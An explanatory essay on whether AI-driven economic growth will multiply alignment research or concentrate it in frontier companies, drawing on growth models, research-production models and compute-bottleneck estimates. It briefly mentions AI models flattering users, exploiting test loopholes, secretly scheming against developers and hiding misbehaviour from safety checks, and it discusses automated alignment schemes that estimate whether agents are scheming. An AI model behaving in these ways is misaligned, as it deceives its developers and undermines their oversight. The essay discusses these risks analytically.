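# Will AI-driven economic growth multiply alignment research or concentrate it?

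## What is being asked, and the quantities that decide it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking whether they do. Developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can pick up habits nobody asked for, such as flattering its users or exploiting loopholes in a test. Capability research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and do both kinds of research. Universities, charities and government institutes do alignment research too.

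AI may soon make the world much richer and make research labour cheap. Either change could multiply alignment research. But companies might put nearly all the new money and labour into capability research, or the extra alignment work might happen only inside the few companies that own the best models. Which outcome is more likely depends on several quantities that people often conflate.

### Alignment, capability and the border between them

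The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The definition above uses the developer's intentions as the standard, which sets aside the political question of whether those intentions are good. Safety research is broader than alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes protection against misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and work on how society recovers from incidents. A figure for "safety" may therefore include a good deal of work that is not alignment research.

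Alignment and capability researchers also have to prove different things. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research must show what it can't be made to do, even by a hostile user or in a situation the tests didn't cover. A capability team would be very pleased with a score of 99.9% on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, but an alignment team has to worry about the remaining 0.1%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that this kind of difficulty may make safety harder to speed up than capability, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour.

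In practice, the border between alignment and capability research is blurred, and the best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training then rewards the model for producing similar answers to those rated highly. Alignment researchers worked on the method as a way to teach aims that are hard to express as a formula. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* reports that when OpenAI applied it to language models under the name InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) performed as well as one with 175 billion. This was both an alignment result, because the small model did what its users asked, and a capability result, because it matched a model more than a hundred times its size. Researchers still argue over the balance. Critics hold that the method made chatbots profitable sooner and drew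 money into a race. Defenders reply that companies would have found some equivalent, and that nobody could study the harder problems before solving the easy ones.

Progress in capability may also depend on alignment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that alignment difficulties will hold back capability, because a company cannot make good use of an AI system it cannot control. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research, though only for the part that improves the product. Measurements of safety and capability can also overlap. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check for this by testing whether scores on a safety benchmark, across many chat models, rise with the models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. Where the correlation is high, a better safety score may only reflect a bigger model. A company's count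 of its own alignment work therefore depends partly on what it chooses to classify as alignment rather than capability.

### The hope and the worry

The hope that growth will multiply alignment research rests partly on larger budgets. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, output pays for more compute (computing power from specialised chips), and compute makes AI more capable still. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue, and they think the company version is already under way. Casper and colleagues put the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year. If a budget grew at anything like that pace, a fixed share of it would soon pay for far more alignment research than is funded today.

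It also depends on labour. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a different loop, in which AI systems that are safe enough to use help with safety research, the results make it possible to use more capable systems safely, and those systems do better safety research in turn. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches such a programme. Copies of one generation of AI agent work with human researchers on techniques for aligning the next generation, and together they estimate the probability that the new agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The humans hand over more of the work with each generation. The plan requires a first agent that is not scheming, and steps between generations small enough for each agent to cope with its successor.

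Carlsmith thinks this is necessary as well as attractive. AI labour will speed up capability research in any case. If human labour still sets the pace of alignment research when that happens, he expects AI systems to become too capable to control fairly quickly, unless developers hold back a great deal.

Companies may not spend the new resources this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a company or country in a close race has reason to put most of its human and AI labour into capability and into fending off rivals. Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, points out that the published safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic depend on AI systems doing alignment research, and doubts that companies will carry out this step. A commenter on the post replied that companies may not need to change their priorities, because one that devotes 5% of its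 resources to alignment both now and later would have a much stronger alignment workforce later, when its AI systems had improved as the problem grew. Chan and colleagues add a concern that would remain even if companies spent generously on alignment. Once AI development needs few human researchers, control over it could pass to a very small number of people, with less scrutiny from the rest of society.

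### An identity for alignment effort

These arguments are easier to compare with one piece of arithmetic. Call the amount of alignment research done in a period, adjusted for the productivity of the people and AI systems doing it, alignment effort. Then

**alignment effort = total research budget × safety share × research output per dollar**

The budget covers all AI research, and the safety share is the fraction spent on safety research. If alignment stays a constant proportion of safety research, the two grow by the same factor. In an invented example, a $1 billion budget triples, the safety share falls from 5% to 3%, and AI tools double what each dollar produces.

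| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research budget | $1,000 million | $3,000 million | × 3 |
| Safety share (of money) | 5% | 3% | × 0.6 |
| Money for safety research | $50 million | $90 million | × 1.8 |
| Research output per dollar (before = 1) | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Alignment effort (in units of the old dollar's output) | 50 million | 180 million | × 3.6 |

Effort rises 3.6 times even though safety's share falls by two fifths. With the same budget and productivity, the share would have to drop below about 0.8% before effort shrank. Neither a falling share nor a growing budget is enough to show whether alignment research is declining or healthy, because effort depends on budget, share and productivity together.

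The identity is true by definition, so the disagreement is about the factors, which do not move independently. The investment that enlarges the budget can also sharpen competition and push the share down. Cunningham and colleagues split growth in research spending into growth in input prices and growth in real research effort. If salaries and chips cost 50% more, a tripled budget buys only twice as much of them, and output per dollar is lower to that extent. Output per dollar is also an average, and the next dollar may achieve less if the best projects already have funding. Finally, 3.6 times the research effort need not solve 3.6 times as many problems.

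The safety share is the hardest of the three factors for outsiders to see. Published measures of it are indirect. For example, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) estimates that safety accounts for from under 1% to 2% of AI publications, but this is a share of papers, not of money or staff.

### Three questions with different answers

Does alignment effort grow in absolute terms? In the worked case it does, by a factor of 3.6.

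Alignment research can grow and still shrink relative to capability research. If everything outside the safety share goes to capability research, and AI tools double output per dollar there too, capability effort in the same case rises about 6.1 times, and alignment research loses about 40% of its size relative to it. The tripled budget doesn't affect this ratio because it multiplies both sides equally. Only the safety share and the difference in productivity gains can change the ratio, so economic growth alone cannot determine whether alignment research grows relative to capability research.

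Alignment research can fall behind capability research without any cut in funding if AI speeds it up less. Suppose the research budget and alignment's share of it stay fixed while AI speeds capability research fourfold and alignment research twofold. Alignment effort doubles but halves relative to capability effort. To restore the old ratio, a company that spends 5% of its research money on safety would have to spend about 9.5%. Nobody knows what ratio is enough. Carlsmith's test is whether the level of capability developers can handle safely stays ahead of the level they have reached, which depends on how much alignment work each advance in capability requires. A falling ratio would be tolerable if one advance in alignment served for many generations of models, but even a steady ratio might be too low if every generation brought new and harder problems.

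A third question is who controls the effort. Suppose total alignment effort is 10 units, with 40% of it outside frontier companies, and the total then rises tenfold while the outside share falls to 10%. Outside effort increases 2.5-fold, from 4 units to 10, but effort inside the companies rises from 6 units to 90. Independent researchers' effort therefore falls from two thirds of the companies' effort to a ninth. If their job is to check the companies' claims, they have much more to check per unit of their own effort.

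Others can benefit from research that a company controls, because the company can publish what it learns. Casper and colleagues argue that companies often have reason to do so, and compare them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Still, whoever controls the research decides which problems researchers take up, what they may publish and whether anyone outside can repeat the experiments.

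### Compute, automated researchers and open-weight models

Much of the new research budget will buy compute, which has several uses that are not interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues separate training compute, which produces the model, from experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Inference compute runs a trained model, including one doing research. They cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of released models. They found no public data on inference compute spent on research, the quantity that would show how much AI labour companies are using.

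An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results, and stress that automation comes in degrees, from a system that suggests hypotheses to teams of agents that carry out every stage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on a single alignment failure, such as deception, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours each and submitted one idea without revising it, whereas the agents could use a score to improve their methods.

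Such agents use inference compute to think and experimental compute to test their ideas. In a laboratory with thousands of agents but few chips for experiments, the chips could limit output. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to express how far one input can replace the other.

Researchers outside the frontier companies often cannot see inside the models they want to study. They can with open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and, with enough compute, run and modify the model. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, so the systems outside researchers can examine freely lag behind the newest ones. Open weights also let people strip out a model's safeguards.

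Several kinds of evidence bear on these quantities. Growth theory can show when a richer society would choose to spend a larger share of its income on safety. Models of the research process help estimate output per dollar, especially how much extra AI labour adds when compute is scarce. Models of competing companies show how rivalry changes the share of compute that goes to safety, given assumptions about what the companies want. Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research measure the systems' output directly, on problems narrow enough to score. Company figures are the best evidence available of actual research speed and spending, though the companies decide what to publish. Records of access to models, information and compute show who can do the work, and records of donations and government grants show how much money reaches people outside the frontier companies.

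## Growth theory: how much a richer society spends on safety

Standard growth models give a reason to expect richer societies to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Someone who already owns a lot gains little from one more purchase, but an extra year of life lets them keep enjoying everything they have. As incomes rise, money therefore does more good keeping people alive than buying them more things. Safety here means anything that lowers the risk of death or catastrophe, such as seat belts, vaccines or pandemic monitoring, and alignment research would be a small part of it.

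### Why the value of life can outpace income

Economists describe the wellbeing a person gets from consumption, c (what they spend on goods and services in a year), with a utility function. A common one is

**u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)**

γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. With γ = 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter of what it was. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, with death counting as zero.

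To express a year of life in money, divide u(c) by u′(c), the wellbeing from one more dollar, which is c^(−γ). Dividing again by c gives the value of the year as a multiple of a year's consumption:

**u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)**

The second term is constant. If γ exceeds 1 and ū is positive, the first term grows with c, so life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. With γ = 2, the ratio is ūc − 1. If ūc starts at 5, the ratio is 4, and doubling consumption raises it to 9. For a person whose consumption rose from $50,000 to $100,000, the value of a year of life would rise from $200,000 to $900,000. To remove a 1% chance of losing that year, they would give up roughly 4% of their consumption before the increase and 9% after it.

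With γ = 1, the ratio becomes ū + log c, which still rises, but slowly. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the ratio is constant, so people have no reason to spend a larger share on staying alive as they get richer.

### When safety's share rises

*Life and Growth* (2013), a manuscript by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, applies this to economic growth. It starts with a game of Russian roulette in which each generation decides whether to do research. Success raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, but with a small probability π the research kills everyone. Research is worth the risk as long as ḡ is greater than π/(1−π) times the value-of-life ratio. To use invented numbers, if success brings 2% growth and the chance of disaster is 0.4%, society should continue research until the ratio reaches about 5. The person in the example above would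 support research before their income doubled and oppose it afterwards.

Research can also make life safer, so Jones built a second model in which scientists and workers produce either consumption goods or life-saving goods. Spending h on life-saving goods lowers the death rate to h^(−β), where β measures how well the spending works. Growth makes each life more valuable relative to consumption, at a rate that depends on γ − 1, but it also leaves fewer deaths to prevent, at a rate that depends on β. Safety's share of workers and scientists rises only if γ is greater than 1 + β. If γ is between 1 and 1 + β, that share shrinks even though life keeps getting more valuable.

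Rich countries appear to be above the threshold. US death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending grew by 4.1% a year, which puts β at no more than about 0.29 if spending caused the whole decline. Safety's share should then rise if γ is above roughly 1.3. Economists often estimate γ at 1.5 or more, though some studies of how people shift consumption over time imply a value below 1. Jones also found that health's share of US research and development spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) adds that the cost of complying with US health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

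Income may not explain all of this. *The rising premium of life part 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that health spending per person in wealthy countries has grown about 13.5-fold since 1950, while income has grown about fourfold. That gap is consistent with Jones's theory, in which spending on life grows faster than income. But the post also notes that middle-income countries today seem to value life more than rich countries did at the same income. This suggests a cause besides wealth, although the post calls the evidence weak.

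Measurements of the value of life are also fragile. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) used growth in the value of life to infer that lifetime wellbeing in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual utility functions imply that it has about doubled. If the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they used, the same method implies that wellbeing has fallen by more than half.

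### The existential risk Kuznets curve

In Jones's second model, technology only ever reduces deaths. AI may be different, because the technology that makes people richer could itself be the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model that case. They study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. The level of technology, A, grows steadily and sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by doing without dangerous products. The hazard rate δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, is

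**δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1**

and δ̄ is a constant. Because α is above zero, technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. Because β is greater than α, society can afford to respond: if it holds consumption at the old level and puts all its new income into safety, the hazard falls. The last condition, β > 1, gives safety spending diminishing returns.

A planner then chooses x at each moment to maximise expected wellbeing, giving less weight to the distant future. While society is poor, the planner gives up no potential consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of it. If γ is above 1, the hazard then falls towards zero fast enough for civilisation to have some chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell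 and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of the same shape for income inequality.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. With these numbers, their formula gives a long-run rate of decline of 0.4% a year, so the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. The rate of decline is proportional to growth, so growth ten times as fast would shorten the halving time to about 17 years.

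Faster growth can therefore make survival more likely because society spends less time at each dangerous level, even though dangerous technology arrives sooner. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

This argument has several weak points when the technology is AI. One is that it assumes acceleration speeds up everything affecting risk by the same proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI-driven growth could resemble this counterexample if it accelerates capability research while alignment research is still limited by slow human judgement.

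The danger may also come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. Doubling the pace of development halves the time spent on each step but raises the hazard per year. Total risk stays the same if the hazard doubles and rises if it more than doubles. A planner who responds with more safety spending can make faster growth safe in a wider range of cases. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner get this result partly by assuming that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new viruses does. They note that this does not hold for equipment that every laboratory needs separately. In AI, a general method of training honest models would cover many models at once, but a detailed examination would have to be repeated for each new model.

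In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth faster than that would still trade safety for consumption.

According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 hazard function addresses this objection by letting technology raise risk directly, but it still assumes that spending can reduce risk faster than technology increases it. Nobody has measured α or β for AI, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose values for them partly to make the curve easy to see.

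Clancy shows that much also depends on the estimate of risk. He compared the benefits of faster science with the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. In the forecasts he used, the harm from ordinary pandemics, even bad ones, was too small to outweigh this benefit. The risk of civilisation ending could outweigh it, but specialists' forecasts of annual extinction risk were about 140 times those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare using the specialists' forecasts, or vastly more than that using the superforecasters'.

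### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took AI's development as given and asked how much protection is worth. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP per person. This is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, so the justified amount depends on how much risk the spending removes. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The calculation counts only people alive today.

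The full model specifies how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With γ = 2, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if society cares about one future generation the size of today's population.

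Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it.

These results may be too large, because the March 2025 version of the model appears to undercount the cost. Its equation for optimal spending seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income. It reduces their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, well under one year's income. When all ten years of cost are counted, no spending is worthwhile in the baseline, or at any initial risk below about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a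 year. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for very large spending therefore holds if a risk of that size falls within the decade, but at 1% it is weaker than the published percentages suggest.

How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones had no data on this and drew values from a wide range. For alignment research, we don't know how much another billion dollars would reduce the chance of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also concludes that a planner would pay a great deal to avoid an AI catastrophe, and would sometimes refuse to build transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated.

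### How much risk to accept

A society can also limit its exposure by using less of a dangerous technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI system that raises consumption by 10% for every year of use, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The best policy is to use it until the value-of-life ratio equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. The ratio in the United States is now about 6. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the ratio is 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. Other values of γ give very different answers.

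| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio at which to stop is 5. Americans are already past it, and for all three values of γ the best choice is never to start.

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth cannot justify much risk. In a second model with a one-time risk, a society with γ = 2 accepts at most a 4.9% risk for permanent growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. A rich society that values life highly might therefore spend heavily on alignment research and still rush to deploy AI for its medical benefits.

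These calculations leave out the option of waiting while alignment research makes the system safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, added this option to Jones's model and considered a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause was worthwhile only if γ was low and either it cut the risk by a tenth or people valued the future nearly as much as the present. Otherwise the loss from delayed growth outweighed the gain in safety. Its author later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected code favours pausing in some further cases. The value of waiting again depends on how much safety research can achieve in that time.

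### From "should" to "will"

Most of these results describe what a planner would choose on everyone's behalf. Real spending comes from individuals, companies and governments, and protection from extinction is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they paid for it. In Jones's spending model, the risk depends on everyone's total spending, so a person who paid their share would barely change the risk if no one else did.

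This weakens the historical evidence as a guide to AI. Better health care mostly protects the people who buy it, and staying at home during the pandemic mostly protected the people who did so. Rising health spending shows that richer people pay more for their own safety, but paying for everyone's safety is much harder to arrange.

The same problem arises between countries and between generations. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, argued in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that, for these reasons, markets and governments are both likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. AI companies also impose risks on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders, and rivalry between developers can make a company less willing to be cautious. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and raises the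 possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

Actual spending has been far below what the models recommend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million a year, as of 2020, for work aimed specifically at existential risk. They think this greatly understates society's total sacrifice for safety, since it omits the cost of regulation. Even so, 1% of US GDP alone would be almost 3,000 times as much.

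If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, the danger could come before growth has made society much richer. In the Kuznets curve simulation, by contrast, the planner starts paying for safety after decades of ordinary growth and adjusts spending instantly. A planner who foresaw rapid growth would spend more in advance, because a better future is more worth protecting, but governments and voters would have to act on a forecast. Money spent in a hurry also achieves less. In Jones's spending model, the risk that remains after the recommended spending is 0.78% if the danger is five years away and 0.62% if it is 20 years away.

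Growth would also have to be large to change how much the public will pay for safety. In Jones's example with γ = 2, a 1% rise in everyone's consumption would raise the value-of-life ratio only from 6 to 6.07. Revenue from frontier models has been growing by several hundred percent a year, so AI companies could have far more to spend long before the public is noticeably richer. During that time, funding for alignment research would depend much more on the companies' choices than on a richer public's demand for safety.

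## Models of research: what more AI labour produces when computing power is limited

AI companies may soon be able to run far more automated researchers than they have human ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems can do expert-level research at about today's running costs. Frontier companies now employ thousands. But a thousand times as many researchers would produce less than a thousand times as much research, because they would duplicate some of one another's work, use up the easier ideas, compete for the same chips and wait for people to check their results. Economists have modelled these losses, mostly for capability research, and they could be larger or smaller for alignment research.

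### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The usual starting point is a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need only half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. If R is research effort, the improvement in A over a year is

**improvement = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)**

where δ is a constant. λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it falls as parallel researchers duplicate more of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice the improvement. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero and effort stays the same, the percentage growth in A slows as A rises.

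The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, r. Each time efficiency doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep growth steady. That factor is about 2.4 if r is 0.8, and about 1.8 if r is 1.2. Suppose AI systems do the research, and doubling efficiency also halves the computing power needed to run them. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the effort this way more than sustains steady growth if r is 1.2, so progress accelerates. It isn't enough if r is 0.8, and progress slows. Economists call a lasting acceleration without extra chips or people a software intelligence explosion.

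Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI, but stress that the data are limited. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

Nobody can make the same estimate for alignment research, which has no measure of progress comparable to algorithmic efficiency. Its feedback loop is also weaker, because a better way to detect deception may make AI researchers safer to use but does not make them cheaper to run. Most of the extra labour for alignment research therefore comes from advances in capability research, which also produce more capable systems that alignment researchers have to deal with.

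### When compute limits output

Research effort itself has ingredients. Economists often combine them with a constant-elasticity function:

**R = [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

K is experimental compute, L is labour (human and AI), w is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w · L^(1−w).

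Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Compute then stays fixed while labour grows.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | About 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

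If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, the amount of compute sets a limit on output that no amount of labour can exceed. At 0.5, a hundred times the labour takes output almost to that limit, which is twice its starting level. Adding chips would then help much more than adding researchers. If compute tripled as well, output would be almost six times its starting level.

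Output also depends on the relative weights of labour and compute. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.75 on compute, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only 3.2-fold. AI research probably gives compute a larger weight than most science does. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. They concluded that a company doing this kind of research in a competitive market would spend roughly five times as large a share of its budget on capital, here computing equipment, as US science and engineering research does.

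Estimates of the elasticity from the rest of the economy suggest a tight limit. A well-known figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing, about 0.7, implies that unlimited labour could make research only five or six times as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports a range of economic estimates that would put the maximum speed-up anywhere between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought finds the low end implausible because abundant AI researchers could optimise every part of the software, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from small ones, options with few equivalents in manufacturing. The economic estimates also describe adding more workers, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster too. Forethought puts the elasticity for AI research between 0.83 and 1, though it calls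 the work a rough research note.

The most damaging objection to the economic estimates is that they are extrapolated too far. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but the formula is used to predict what happens when labour grows a hundredfold or more. This also weakens Forethought's own range. In the table, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give fairly similar results for a hundredfold increase in labour, but 15 and 100 for a ten-thousandfold increase.

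### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company minimising the cost of a given amount of research will respond by using more compute per employee, and the elasticity measures the size of that response. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to about 2% more compute per employee.

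The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. The second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As models grow, each experiment uses more compute, so a company can buy more chips every year and still be unable to run more experiments. That version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

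The two results support opposite forecasts, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. The first has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first result were correct.

The data are weak in both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is especially damaging to the second version, because a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and they have to infer the effect of experiments from data in which their number is constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". The headcounts also included sales and operations staff, and many of the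 wages came from job postings and salary websites.

The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They report that their results were qualitatively similar in every check, but an elasticity below 1 means that compute would eventually limit output. With equal weights, though, the limit would be more than 300 times the starting level.

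Forethought offers a historical argument against the second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought says it did not. However, the number of researchers also grew, so extra labour may have made up for the lost experiments. That would still count against an elasticity near zero. The evidence is consistent with a wide range of elasticities, both above and below 1.

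### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Even if extra labour is useful, AI has to supply enough of it to keep research accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be. With compute and human staff held fixed, AI progress accelerates by itself if

**return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1**

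They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so the last factor is about 6.5. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

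To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the average per point below 9%. Making people faster also raises total research effort by less than it raises their own output, because compute is an input too. But they expect each point to have a larger effect as AI systems take over more of the work, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of later points. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that research inputs triple each year. OpenAI reported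 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who cite this calculation, judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The companies' own figures for research speed are a better guide to whether those systems have reached it.

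The calculation leaves out the loop in which revenue from AI pays for more compute. This loop can keep research accelerating when the software loop alone is too weak, and it eases the shortage that makes extra labour less useful. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres, and much of the spending comes from investors rather than customers. Local opposition can also hinder construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

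They also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become extremely good at tasks where a computer can score each attempt, such as making a program run faster, while improving slowly at work that needs judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It might also be brief. For example, if a program already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, AI labour can at most double its speed.

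A narrow acceleration would be bad for alignment research if much of that research depends on judgement. Capability would advance quickly, but the AI systems doing the work would help much less in deciding whether their successors were safe.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

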